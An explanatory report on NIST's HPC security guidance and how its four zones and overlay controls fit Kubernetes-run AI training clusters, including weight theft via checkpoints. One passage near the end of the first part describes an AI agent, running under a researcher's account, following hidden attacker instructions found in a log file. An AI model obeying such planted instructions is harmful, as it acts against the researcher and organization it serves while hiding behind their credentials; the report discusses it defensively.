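# NIST's security architecture for high-performance computing, applied to AI training clusters

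## What are NIST's HPC security documents, and what is an AI training cluster?

High-performance computing (HPC) connects many computers over fast networks so that they work as one machine on large parallel jobs, such as simulating physics or training artificial intelligence (AI) models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes security guidance for federal computer systems, has issued three documents on protecting these machines. Special Publication (SP) 800-223 divides an HPC system into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage, and lists the threats to each. SP 800-234 adapts NIST's standard security requirements to those zones. SP 800-239, a draft released in July 2026, compares HPC systems with AI data centers.

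Companies that train large AI models run similar machines, but their engineers often operate them by sending requests to application programming interfaces (APIs) rather than by logging in and typing commands, as scientists do on a shared supercomputer. NIST's zones were drawn for shared supercomputers and may not describe these clusters.

### Controls, baselines and the three documents

A control is a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. NIST numbers its controls in a catalogue, SP 800-53, where AC-2, for example, covers account management. A baseline is a predefined selection from that catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets out three for security, one each for systems of low, moderate and high impact, where impact means the harm that would follow if protection failed.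 Each organization then tailors its baseline to its own systems and risks. An overlay does that tailoring once for a whole class of systems. It may be a full set of controls with supporting notes, according to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, and drafting one lets a community of operators agree on what the controls should mean for them. Federal agencies must apply a minimum set of controls from the catalogue, but private companies may use this material voluntarily.

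Supercomputer operators had good reason to want an overlay. NIST set up an HPC Security Working Group in 2016, and Guo (2024), in *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, listed standard controls that its members considered inapplicable or unreasonable. SI-3(1) concerned antivirus software, but scanning is not feasible on storage as large as a supercomputer's. CM-7(5) required operators to account for all software on the system, which the group thought impossible. CM-11(1) would have kept users from installing their own software, although researchers on these machines routinely modify and recompile their programs. Guo also reported that the guidance lacked implementation details and that people interpreted the same control in very different ways.

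The group first set out a shared vocabulary and left the controls for later. NIST (2023) opened a draft of SP 800-223 to public comment on 6 February 2023, and the final text followed on 9 February 2024. Its fourteen authors came from eleven institutions, nearly all government bodies, national laboratories and universities; one author worked at Amazon. In *High-Performance Computing Security*, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) describe the final text as a conceptual guide, expressly not a checklist of requirements.

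SP 800-234, a security overlay, introduced the requirements. The news page of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (2017) dates the draft to 1 May 2025 and the final version to 4 May 2026. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline and adds guidance or discussion to 60 controls. Its release notice, NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), lists AI model training among the uses of the systems it covers. The draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), came out on 27 July 2026, with comments due by 25 September. Guo works in NIST's computer security division, which produced the HPC documents, and Tomlinson works in NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

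### From supercomputer to AI training cluster

Each computer in an HPC system is a node. Guo and colleagues explain that a compute node has the same kinds of parts as a desktop machine but is tuned for heavy calculation, and that a system may have from a few nodes to tens of thousands. Some nodes also have graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once.

An interconnect such as InfiniBand links the nodes into a supercomputer, moving data between them at high speed and with very little delay. It also supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one node read or write another's memory without going through the operating system's kernel, the core program that normally checks what each process may do. The nodes mount a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers and can move data at up to terabytes per second.

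A scientist typically logs in to an HPC system through one of a few login nodes and submits a job to a scheduler, the software that finds free compute nodes for it. People from unrelated projects share the same hardware, sometimes under different security rules. Administrators work on separate management servers that ordinary users don't need to access.

An AI training cluster resembles this machine. It also has compute nodes, a fast network, a scheduler and several tiers of storage, and Guo and Tomlinson use the same four zones for it. (Their term "AI data center" also covers inference, which means running finished models to answer requests.) The first difference they describe is density. A scientific machine may have GPUs on only some of its nodes, while an AI cluster has servers and racks full of GPUs or other accelerators. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators within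 a node or rack, and InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet connects the racks. The chips calculate with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, whereas scientific work uses 32 or 64 bits.

Differences in storage and scheduling affect who can break in more than number formats, which have little effect. Much scientific data sits in a file system that the nodes mount, and the operating system on each node enforces the file permissions. AI clusters keep much of their data in object storage, which has no mounted directories and in its basic form only lets programs put in or get out a named object. To get an object, a program sends a web request with credentials attached. The scheduler may also differ. Many scientific machines use Slurm, which is common on AI clusters too, but Guo and Tomlinson report growing use of Kubernetes, a scheduler that came from web services.

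Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI clusters fails every day and sometimes every hour, and that one failed node can set off a cascade that halts a run lasting weeks. Engineers therefore save frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state from which the work can resume. A long run leaves behind many large files, each containing the model as it was when the file was saved.

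### Slurm and Kubernetes

According to the *Overview* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, Slurm allocates nodes to users for a period of time, starts and monitors work on those nodes, and manages the queue when demand exceeds supply. A central program, slurmctld, tracks resources and work. A second program, slurmd, runs on every compute node, where it waits for work, executes it and reports back. SchedMD compares slurmd to a remote shell. Administrators group nodes into partitions, which act as queues, each with its own limits on job size, running time and permitted users.

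A user starts parallel work with a command such as srun, which sends a request to launch a job step to the compute nodes. The central program issues a digitally signed credential that proves to the nodes that the user may run there. The job normally runs under the user's own Linux account, so ordinary file permissions apply. Slurm also has an optional web API, but users usually work from the command line on a login node.

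Kubernetes runs programs in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, and a node starts it from a stored file called an image. Containers on the same node share that node's kernel, so they are less isolated from each other than separate machines are. The smallest unit Kubernetes manages is the pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* defines as one or more containers that always run together on one node and share network and storage resources.

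A Kubernetes cluster consists of worker nodes, which run the pods, and a control plane, the set of services that manage the cluster's state. The Kubernetes component overview lists the main parts. The API server is the front end, which receives requests from people and programs to create, inspect or delete pods and other objects. A database called etcd holds all the cluster's data. The scheduler finds pods that have no node yet and assigns each to a suitable one. Controllers compare what users have requested with what is running and correct any difference. For example, if a node fails, a controller replaces the pods that were running on it. On each worker node, an agent called the kubelet makes sure that the assigned pods are running, and a container runtime runs their containers.

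The user only has to send the API server a description of the desired result, and the components produce it. No user needs an account on a worker node. The identity that matters is the one the API server recognizes, which need not correspond to any Linux user on the machine where the work runs.

"Namespace" has two meanings here, and confusing them leads to bad security decisions. A Kubernetes namespace is a named group of objects such as pods and stored passwords. Operators often give each team its own namespace, with permissions and quotas attached. A Linux namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes a private view of resources such as the network or the process list, and container runtimes use it to isolate containers. A Kubernetes namespace by itself restricts what people can do through the API but does not separate the hardware, so two teams with separate namespaces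 may still have pods on the same node, sharing a kernel.

By default, Kubernetes places each pod individually, which suits a web service whose copies are interchangeable. A training run can't make progress until all its pods are running, so a thousand pods could hold expensive GPUs idle while waiting for the last one. Kubernetes' *Workloads* describes all-or-nothing placement, but as an alpha feature of version 1.35 that is off by default. Operators can install extensions that do the same job, but these add more software that helps determine where work runs.

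### Cloud control planes and identity permissions

A rented cluster has a second control plane above the Kubernetes one. This cloud control plane is the provider's set of APIs that customers use to create and delete machines, networks, disks, storage buckets (which hold the data in object storage) and often the Kubernetes cluster itself. Many providers also offer to run the Kubernetes API server and its database for the customer.

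Identity permissions govern what each caller may do with those APIs. A permission specifies which identity may take which action on which resource. For example, it may let an identity read objects in a particular bucket or create machines in a particular network. The identity can be a person or a program. A training pod that needs data from a bucket can obtain temporary credentials for an identity that is allowed to read it. An engineer with sufficient rights in the cloud account may be able to copy a disk or change the image that nodes start from, without logging in to a node or sending a request to Kubernetes.

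Cloud providers and their customers also share responsibility for security. Guo and colleagues note in an appendix on cloud systems that when a customer rents a machine, the provider is typically responsible for physical security and for the machine's trustworthiness until the customer's operating system takes over. The customer must secure the operating system and everything that runs on it. This division varies by provider and service. Guo and colleagues also suggest using a provider's virtual private clouds, which are isolated networks created in software, to separate HPC zones.

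### One training job from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to train a model with one trillion parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. The company rents 1,024 nodes with eight GPUs each, 8,192 GPUs in all, and runs them with Kubernetes.

The researcher signs in with a company account and sends a job description from a laptop to the API server. The description specifies the image to run, the number of pods, the GPUs each pod needs, the location of the training data and the job's namespace. The API server authenticates the researcher, checks that they may create jobs in that namespace, and records the job in etcd. A controller creates 1,024 pods, and the scheduler assigns one to each node, using an extension that places either all of the pods or none. On every node, the kubelet has the container runtime fetch the image from a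 registry, a server that stores images, and start the container with access to all eight GPUs. The image contains the company's training code and a large amount of open-source software written outside the company.

The pods then load their training data. Earlier jobs have split the raw text into tokens, the short units a language model trains on, and stored them as objects. Each pod uses its temporary credentials to request its share and keeps a working copy on the node's local disk.

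Training then begins. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up two terabytes, far too much for one GPU, so the software splits them up. Suppose that 64 nodes hold one copy of the model, with about four gigabytes of weights per GPU. The cluster then holds sixteen copies. Each copy processes a different batch of text and computes a gradient, a set of numbers showing how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The sixteen copies average their gradients, an operation called all-reduce, and apply the same update so that they remain identical, then move on to the next batch. Each round sends a burst of traffic across the fast network, mostly by RDMA from one node's memory to another's. None of this traffic passes through the API server. Kubernetes started the pods, but it does not monitor what they send one another at this stage.

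At regular intervals, the job writes a checkpoint containing the two terabytes of weights and the state of the optimizer, the part of the software that turns gradients into updates. The optimizer commonly keeps three additional four-byte numbers for every parameter, which add twelve terabytes and bring the checkpoint to about fourteen. The pods write the checkpoint in pieces, all at the same time, to a parallel file system or object storage. When a node fails, a controller creates a new pod, the scheduler places it on a spare node, and the run resumes from the last checkpoint. A thief would need only the weights to run the model, and anyone whose credentials can read the checkpoint can copy them without access to the GPUs.

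On a traditional supercomputer, the researcher would have logged in to a login node and submitted the job from there. In this example, nobody logs in to any machine in the cluster, and the job's permissions are set partly in Kubernetes and partly in the cloud account. Guo and colleagues name both Kubernetes and Slurm as schedulers, place them in the management zone, and treat cloud and containerized systems as variants of their architecture. But in their description, the scheduler accepts requests only from nodes inside the system's perimeter, apart from a possible web interface with its own login, and the researcher's laptop is outside that perimeter.

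NIST's zones were drawn for shared scientific supercomputers, and they may fit clusters that people operate through APIs at some boundaries but not others. A supercomputer administrator would immediately recognize the compute nodes and the fast network in the example. It is harder to place the API server, which every user calls and which also controls the whole cluster, on NIST's diagram. The same is true of a storage bucket that anyone with the right credentials can access.

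## What are the four zones, and what threats does NIST assign to them?

Guo explained in slides for the HPC User Forum in April 2024 that an HPC system is divided into zones because they provide different services and face different threats, so different security guidance may apply to each. For example, a login server open to the internet needs protection against password guessing, while a compute node that no outsider can reach is at greater risk from other users' jobs.

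| Zone | Function | Typical machines | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Connects the system to outside networks and checks who is logging in | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators, from outside |
| Management | Configures and monitors the whole system and schedules its jobs | Servers for scheduling, identity, logs and node images; network switches | Administrators only, through extra checks |
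| Computing | Runs large parallel jobs | Compute nodes, often with GPUs, on a fast network | Users' jobs, which the scheduler places; on some systems, users who log in to a node |
| Data storage | Holds users' data | Parallel file systems, longer-term storage and archives | Jobs on compute nodes; users, by way of the access zone |

### The access and management zones

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, so most of its threats are the usual internet attacks. Guo and colleagues list denial of service (overloading a server until it stops responding), network scanning, password guessing, session hijacking and interception of traffic between user and server. Web portals are also vulnerable to phishing, defacement and code injection. Honest users can also introduce a malicious program by downloading it for use inside the system. Many people may work on the same login node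 at once, and one may see the commands another has typed or use a network port another has opened.

General IT security products suit this zone because its nodes work much like office servers. But firewalls can slow large transfers, so sites often put their data transfer nodes in a Science DMZ, a part of the network outside the main firewall with its own, simpler filtering. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security*, the public draft of SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2023), did not mention multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity at login. The final version describes it as a proven way to reduce the risk of unauthorized access.

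Administrators reach the management zone by first logging in to the access zone, then passing through a bastion host (a hardened server that controls entry) or a virtual private network (VPN) with a separate login. The servers that hold the system's configuration often have even tighter rules and fewer administrators. Ordinary users don't use these machines directly but depend on the services that run there.

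The zone's main threat comes from that dependence. Schedulers and similar programs act on behalf of users and hold high privileges, so an attacker who compromises one may gain those privileges. Depending on the system's configuration, full control of one compute node may also give an attacker full control of the rest. Guo and colleagues add that a malicious user may try to log in, and that an operator who runs this zone in a cloud takes on the cloud's risks.

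### The computing and data storage zones

The major threat in the computing zone comes from tenants sharing the same nodes. One tenant may learn another's secrets through a side-channel attack, which infers them from traces such as timing on the shared hardware. A tenant may also find secrets in data that a previous job left behind, so Guo and colleagues advise cleaning nodes between jobs. If the system uses containers, a program may also break out of its container and reach the node it runs on.

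Many of the other threats in this zone are accidents. A wrong setting or a bug in a researcher's program can use up resources or bring down the whole system. People who run work unrelated to the machine's purpose can do the same.

Accelerators and fast interconnects may not have had thorough security testing, and their speed makes suspicious activity hard to spot. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) may also bypass kernel protections such as SELinux, a Linux feature that limits what each process can access.

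The data storage zone contains several kinds of storage. The parallel file system is a short-term workspace, and some operators delete files there once they reach a certain age. Campaign storage keeps a project's data for years, and archives keep it for decades. Some systems also have burst buffers, fast caches between the compute nodes and the parallel file system. When each node has its own buffer, total checkpoint write speed grows with the number of nodes.

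In the data storage zone, attackers may delete or corrupt data, or insert false data. Authorized users may mishandle sensitive files, and even a file's name, author and size can reveal something about its contents. Some of the zone's many disks will fail. Legitimate work can also make a parallel file system unavailable, for example when a user lists a directory with millions of files.

At this scale, backup, recovery and forensic copying may all be infeasible, and operators often don't back up user data by default, so a mistaken deletion can be permanent. Because the nodes themselves enforce file permissions, Guo and colleagues warn against mounting these file systems outside the system's security boundary. In the draft, they called only confidentiality and integrity essential in this zone. In the final version, they added availability and advice to plan for ransomware.

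### Separate physical networks

On a traditional supercomputer, separate physical networks keep much of the traffic in one zone from reaching another. Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of network and highly recommend having several.

The management network lets administrators control nodes remotely. Modern servers often have a management interface that works independently of the main processor and the operating system. An administrator can use it to restart a frozen machine or install a different operating system. An intruder who reached the interface could do the same, so only authorized administrators may use this network.

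The high-performance network is the fast interconnect, which also links the compute nodes to storage. Operators can add auxiliary networks, such as a user network that connects the access zone to the compute nodes so that people can share data or log in to those nodes.

Each network is private and has its own address range. Traffic stays within its network, which makes monitoring easier. Operators connect only the nodes that need a given network, so an intruder on one network can't automatically reach every machine. If a network fails, administrators can use another to find the fault.

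The separation has gaps, some of them deliberate. Login nodes have public internet addresses. Operators may also install a proxy, a server that relays requests, so that users on a private network can download software. Guo and colleagues advise extra caution with proxies. A compute node may belong to both the high-performance network and the user network, so anyone who takes over the node gains access to both.

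The draft gave this advice under a heading that referred to multiple physical networks. The final heading refers to network segmentation, which also covers networks divided by software, but the advice itself hardly changed. For cloud customers, the broader term matters more than the advice, because they can't lay cables in a provider's building.

### Threats that cross the zones

HPC designers put speed first, sometimes at the expense of resilience. Guo and colleagues write that designers often knowingly leave out redundancy, which makes the system more vulnerable to attacks such as denial of service. A spare system usually costs too much, and most HPC missions have no service-level agreement (a formal promise of availability) that would justify one, so the money goes into building the best single machine possible.

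Supply chain problems threaten every zone. Attackers may steal proprietary information from suppliers, tamper with hardware or alter software. Some components come from only a few manufacturers, so operators can't easily switch, and few people have the training to support them. Insiders may also cause harm by accident or upload malicious code on purpose. Physical threats include fires, floods, break-ins and attacks on power, cooling or water.

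Guo and colleagues give each of these threats a short paragraph and offer few remedies. They recommend tools for checking where containers come from and what is in them, but say nothing about vetting staff or guarding buildings. Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power, cooling, the supply chain and personnel to separate work.

SP 800-223 also doesn't rank the threats by likelihood or distinguish attackers by skill, so readers can learn where an attack might come from but not how strong an attacker to prepare for. *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a meeting that NIST and the National Science Foundation held in March 2023, while the draft was open for comment. Participants described attackers ranging from adventure-seeking students to nation-states. They judged that a novice posed little risk of lasting harm, while a disgruntled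 insider with access to the whole system could corrupt many projects for a long time.

### Why HPC differs from office IT

Many security tools are designed for a single computer. Guo and colleagues give the example of forensic software that works well for preserving the disk and memory of one server but would be unreasonable to install on every node of a supercomputer. Other tools may stop working on nodes whose storage is elsewhere on the network. The US Defense Department's configuration standards, called Security Technical Implementation Guides, mostly cover ordinary servers and desktops, so three national laboratories helped write one for an HPC operating system.

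Even a tool that works may slow the jobs. Guo and colleagues think HPC users may value security only as long as it doesn't significantly delay their research. Operators at the workshop likewise said that users who can't work effectively on one system may move to another. A discussion group there reported that logging every file read slows large parallel file systems, and suggested recording access by directory instead.

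The workshop participants did not settle which tools are worthwhile. One group listed antivirus scanning among the effective measures and antivirus software among the least effective. Another group proposed scanning mainly the nodes where files enter and the file systems that hold system and configuration data, which would avoid reading petabytes of research data.

Users also run their own code, which few offices allow. The operators on one workshop panel agreed that scientists need this freedom, but said it made vulnerable software harder to find and patch. Much of the code is open source, which brings supply-chain risks. Guo and colleagues note that the software that researchers write themselves may be of low quality. Research groups sharing a machine may also need access to different parts of the same data.

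To limit how much security slows the system, Guo and colleagues suggest measuring each tool's effect on speed, planning for security from the start, and applying different rules to external, internal and backend nodes.

These differences apply only partly to a company that trains its own models. Its researchers also change their code often and want their jobs to run fast. But they all work for one employer, which can set a single security policy and require multi-factor authentication, a measure that one workshop panelist found hard to arrange for users from other organizations.

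### Diskless, virtual and cloud systems

Appendix A of SP 800-223 covers systems that depart from the standard design, such as diskless systems, whose nodes load an operating system image over the network each time they start. The appendix warns that these images may contain secrets, such as administrators' login keys, and that operators must protect them from unauthorized access.

A virtualized system uses a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. It usually also has an orchestration layer, which decides where the virtual machines run, and often software-defined networking, which lets administrators create and change networks without moving cables. Each layer has interfaces that an attacker could exploit, and misconfiguring a layer can expose data or give someone excessive privileges.

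Virtualization can also improve security. The standard design puts everyone's jobs in one computing zone, but Guo and colleagues write that software-defined networking can place a single workload, even one that spans many nodes, in its own isolated compute zone. An AI developer could isolate a training run this way, so that a compromised job elsewhere in the cluster would have no network path to it.

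Scientists may run individual programs in containers on an otherwise traditional supercomputer, or the HPC system itself may run as a set of containers under an orchestrator. Appendix A covers the second case, and most of its advice on virtual machines also applies to it.

The advice on containers changed between the two versions. In the draft, Guo and colleagues suggested restrictions that might include forbidding containers to have their own network stack, the software that handles a machine's network connections. They also suggested banning container development on the system. In the final version, they dropped both ideas and wrote that carefully implemented containers may improve security. They now suggest using network namespaces, which give a container its own network stack, to limit what it can reach. Kubernetes normally gives every pod its own network namespace, so the draft's restriction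 on network stacks would have ruled out the usual way of running Kubernetes.

NIST also changed its treatment of cloud systems. The draft presented the cloud mainly as a flexible way to buy computing capacity and favored private clouds. Appendix A replaces this with the advice on shared responsibility and on separating zones with virtual private clouds. It also advises operators to permit only explicitly approved interactions at each layer, and to use dedicated links or VPNs between their own buildings and the cloud.

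Guo and colleagues don't say in the appendix which zone a provider's control plane belongs to. Someone with enough rights on the control plane can change the virtual networks that separate the zones.

### What the model assumes

SP 800-223 is a conceptual guide, a label Guo and colleagues added only in the final version, so a cluster can't pass or fail it. A cluster without login nodes, for example, breaks no rule. The useful test is whether something in the cluster stops the attacks that each of NIST's boundaries would stop. Those boundaries depend on several assumptions, which the document doesn't list in one place.

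In NIST's architecture, the system has a single perimeter, with trusted machines inside it. The management networks don't extend beyond it, and the scheduler is largely closed to outside machines. Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services, who co-wrote SP 800-223, questioned this approach at the 2023 workshop in a talk called "Beyond the Walled Garden." According to the summary by Guo and colleagues, Wofford argued that HPC was spreading beyond a single trusted zone and that custom controls for every interaction would not scale. Wofford proposed putting the whole infrastructure behind unified APIs that enforce access policies, and creating trusted zones on demand for each tenant or application. The isolated workloads in Appendix A are a partial step toward this, but the main diagram still has one perimeter. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centers lists another talk by Wofford,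 "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?"

NIST also assumes that only the access zone faces outward. That zone need not be in the same building as the supercomputer. Williams (2025), in *What Isambard has learned from the cloud*, describes the Isambard supercomputers at the University of Bristol and uses NIST's zones in a diagram of one of them. The team treats the cloud as a security boundary. Users prove their identity entirely off-site, and the site then decides what they may do. The zones still apply, but the supercomputer now relies on an off-site login service.

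In this model, ordinary users may not log in to the management servers, but they may use services on them, such as by sending requests to the scheduler. Guo and colleagues described this more openly in the draft, where they wrote that the management zone gave users an interface, through a portal in the access zone, for obtaining computing services and configuring their access to storage. They cut that sentence from the final definition of the zone. It would have suited AI clusters well, since their users do much the same through APIs.

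The architecture also assumes that one operator runs everything. In the standard design, the management zone controls the software on every compute node and configures storage and networks. One group at the 2023 workshop wanted NIST to promote a definition of HPC as a single system rather than a collection of a thousand. Appendix A departs from this assumption by dividing responsibility between provider and customer. *XaaS* (2024), a proposal for combining HPC with cloud computing, says that HPC sites generally trust users after a careful admission check and the users trust the administrators, but that cloud providers accept strangers with a credit card and some large customers don't trust the provider's staff. An AI company that rents its cluster may therefore need protection from the people who run the hardware, and the four zones have no boundary for that.

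Finally, HPC controls generally treat any authorized action as legitimate. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) criticizes established HPC security, including SP 800-223, for making this assumption when AI agents work under a researcher's account. An agent might read a log file that contains an attacker's hidden instructions and follow them. File permissions and scheduler records can't show whether the researcher asked for the action, because it runs under the same account either way.

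## What does the security overlay ask of each zone, and who follows it?

NIST's requirements for the four zones are in the security overlay, SP 800-234. According to Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), the final version has the same moderate baseline and number of tailored controls as the draft. The control wording discussed below comes from the May 2025 draft and may differ in the final version.

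### How NIST built the overlay

Of the overlay's 288 controls, 287 come from the moderate baseline. NIST added the other, AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. Operators may set this limit higher than an office would, to allow for the many interactive jobs on an HPC system.

Most of the 288 controls apply as written in NIST's catalogue. The draft puts the number with HPC notes at 60, but its summary table marks 61, and the chapter containing the notes has 61 entries. The count of 60 covers only controls from the baseline and leaves out AC-10, which NIST added and which also has notes.

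The notes take two forms. Supplemental guidance covers how operators should apply a control on an HPC system, or which exceptions they may make. A discussion gives reasons and suggests ways to manage the risk. By a count of the table, 24 controls have supplemental guidance, often with a discussion as well, and 37 have only a discussion. The two forms overlap in places; for example, one of the largest exceptions in the overlay, on logging in again during a session, appears in a discussion.

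Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for each organization to fill in, such as how often to review a list or how soon to log out an idle user. NIST fills in very few of them. One is the maximum time between reviews of the functions each zone needs, which NIST sets at one year, though it suggests quarterly reviews for the access and management zones. Operators have to choose their own limits for session length, log retention and patching.

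The overlay is based on four zones, but 49 of the 61 annotated controls have the same notes for all of them. The other 12 have notes for particular zones. Ten of these cover the computing zone, seven the access zone, and five each the management and data storage zones, with some covering several zones. This table shows the main differences between zones in the draft.

| Zone | What operators should do | What they may relax |
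|---|---|---|
| Access | Admit all authorized users and administrators; route users' outside connections through this zone | Longer sessions; users' own software; repeated logins |
| Management | Admit only administrators, by a separate path; keep the most detailed logs; require normal re-authentication | Login banners |
| Computing | Admit users only to nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them; clear GPUs between users | Sessions that last as long as the job; users' own software; repeated logins; detailed logs; emergency power |
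| Data storage | Let only administrators log in to the servers, and make them re-authenticate | Regular integrity checks of whole file systems; login banners |

Some of the exceptions are small, such as the one for login banners. Many organizations display a legal notice whenever someone logs in, but on a supercomputer the notice can end up in a job's output, and the researcher then has to remove it. Users who have accepted the notice once don't need to see it again in the other zones.

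NIST sorts the annotated controls into 14 groups by subject, such as logging, backup and user sessions. One group contains two controls that NIST considers mostly irrelevant to HPC. SC-15 covers shared devices such as conference cameras and microphones, and SC-18 covers mobile code, such as the scripts a website runs in a visitor's browser. SC-18 may be more relevant than NIST assumes, because researchers can use supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol through Jupyter notebooks, which run in a browser (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*).

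### Logging in once

Many of the notes relax a control because it would slow the machine or interrupt its users. In *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* (2026), Ian Lee, one of the overlay's seventeen authors and now an employee of the security company ShorePoint, traces these trade-offs to the way US government laboratories used to work. Small groups of vetted researchers used machines that had little or no connection to other networks, so operators could accept weaker controls inside. A company that trains its own models also has few users, all of them employees. But its cluster may be in a rented cloud, and the weights are worth far more to a thief than most simulation results, so the company needs to reassess each exception.

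IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) require administrators and ordinary users to use multi-factor authentication to enter the system. They may then connect from node to node without it, as long as they keep the same identity. This exception is necessary because a parallel job may open connections among hundreds of nodes, and nobody could approve each one with a phone or a hardware key. Anyone who changes identity must use multi-factor authentication again, and an organization may also require it to enter particular zones. Federal sites that use government smart cards may accept other methods from outside researchers.

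The reasoning about node-to-node connections also applies to a company's training run, though the allowance for outsiders matters less there. The risk is that an intruder who takes over a session can reach everything that identity can. An AI agent running under a researcher's account can likewise reach everything the researcher can. Pods and other programs can't use a phone or a hardware key, so a rule about how people log in covers only part of the access on a cluster run through APIs, where programs hold many of the credentials.

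IA-11 normally requires users to prove their identity again after a set time or event. NIST observes that operators of HPC systems often set the time to infinity, because logging in again would interrupt people who are debugging a program, exploring results on screen or downloading many files. Administrators in the management zone should still re-authenticate normally, and those in the data storage zone must. Ordinary users who reach their files through a mounted file system need no further authorization after entering the system.

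Isambard-AI shows that a large AI machine can operate without this exception. Alam and colleagues explain that researchers who log in through its off-site login service receive a short-lived digital certificate for their project accounts. Administrators use hardware keys and separate, time-limited roles. In an emergency, staff outside the Isambard team can cut off one user or shut down the whole login service.

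None of this has to disturb a batch job, because the scheduler runs the job after the researcher has logged in and submitted it. The Bristol team designed and deployed the system in less than six months, but the team was small and had few older systems to preserve, which it considered a great advantage. An established computing center that has to keep thousands of users' scripts working might find the change harder. The team reported that most users liked the cloud-style login, apart from some who knew only traditional clusters.

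A company with one long run has little reason to waive re-authentication. In the training job described earlier, the researcher sent a request from a laptop and nobody stayed logged in to a node, so the company could make the researcher sign in again every few hours without stopping any GPUs. The pods would still need fresh credentials, but software can renew those automatically.

### Keeping sessions open

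Office systems commonly log people out when they stop typing. On a supercomputer, a user who appears idle may be waiting for other nodes to finish, and NIST warns that logging them out could leave jobs hanging in the computing zone. Users can also lose their place in the scheduler's queue when an interactive session ends. Operators may therefore set longer idle limits in the access zone, and they should leave users logged in to compute nodes while their jobs are running.

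The notes describe two ways to limit the risk. Users can run their programs inside tools such as GNU Screen or tmux, which keep a program running after the connection closes, so the operator can end an idle connection without losing any work. Operators who control the computers that people connect from can also lock those computers' screens. This is easier for a company, which can manage every employee's laptop, than for a university, which has to admit visitors with machines it doesn't own.

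Engineers at AI companies sometimes work interactively on GPU nodes, for example to find out why a run has slowed down. That is a reason to allow long sessions on a few nodes set aside for debugging, but not on every node of the main run.

Some federal operators are moving toward clusters where nobody works interactively. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025) summarizes a September 2025 meeting of government HPC security specialists. In one design they discussed, researchers prepare their work in a less restricted area, and a more restricted set of compute nodes runs only submitted jobs. A training cluster run through Kubernetes could work similarly, and its operators would then have little use for the overlay's exceptions on idle sessions.

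### Logging the computing zone least

A program running on a thousand nodes may record the same event a thousand times. NIST warns that this volume can slow an HPC system, and that a sudden surge can overflow the logging service. Under AU-2, operators should remove duplicate records and may also record fewer kinds of event if they can tolerate the risk. Following federal guidance, NIST gives the management zone the most detailed logs and the access zone the next most detailed. Under AU-3, the data storage zone comes third and the computing zone last.

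NIST cautions that logging fewer privileged actions, such as those of administrators, may be riskier than summarizing or discarding other events. It also recommends collecting logs centrally and responding quickly if the collection service fails. Diskless nodes cannot store their logs locally while it is down.

The ranking makes sense if the main worry is an intruder taking control of the whole machine, since that would happen in the management zone. But a company that trains a valuable model also worries about theft of the weights, which are in GPU memory and in checkpoints. These belong to the computing and data storage zones, the two at the bottom of the list. An intruder with one researcher's credentials might copy a checkpoint without touching a management server.

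Having few users doesn't reduce log volume much, because volume depends mainly on the number of nodes and processes. But it may make the logs easier to interpret. During one long training run, every pod starts from the same image and does nearly the same work for weeks, so a pod that contacted an unfamiliar address would stand out more than it would among a hundred unrelated science projects. The company could keep detailed records of only a few events, such as connections leaving the computing zone and requests to read checkpoints.

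Choosing those events is still difficult, and Lee's slides list the choice of the most valuable ones as a question for the community. According to the slides, participants at the September 2025 meeting discussed tools based on eBPF, a Linux feature that can record detailed activity from inside the kernel. They also discussed auditd, Linux's standard audit service. Its effect on speed varies with the workload, and it depends on the order of its rules. Lee's 2026 article adds that HPC sites often have too few analysts and no model of normal behavior for spotting anomalies.

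Alam and colleagues put monitoring in a separate zone, which NIST's architecture doesn't do. Isambard's Security Zone is in a separate cloud account that only administrators with time-limited security roles can enter, and an outside company watches for threats around the clock. An intruder who took over the management zone would therefore still have to break into that account to erase the monitoring records.

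### Letting users run their own software

In the standard catalogue, CM-7(5) requires an organization to block all software except the programs on an approved list. NIST's working group had complained that this was impossible on a research machine, and NIST agreed. The overlay allows users' own programs in the access and computing zones if the system's mission calls for them, because operators would otherwise have to update an approved list continuously.

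Other controls limit what those programs can do. Users should run them without special privileges, and operators should consider keeping different projects apart. Under CM-11, users install software in their own directories and decide who else may use it. Users should not put it in the default locations that everyone's programs load from unless it meets the organization's policies. NIST does not allow unprivileged user software in the management and data storage zones.

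These rules suit a machine where one researcher's bad program mainly threatens that researcher's own data. In a training run, the code can read all of the model's weights. Running it without administrator privileges protects the node's operating system but does not stop the code from sending the weights elsewhere.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same control in the opposite way. The draft is also an overlay on NIST's catalogue and comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Any system with direct access to the most sensitive models would sit in a "weight enclave," where only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature could run, and nobody could write and run code interactively. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models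 could run unreviewed experiments on confined machines with limited privileges.

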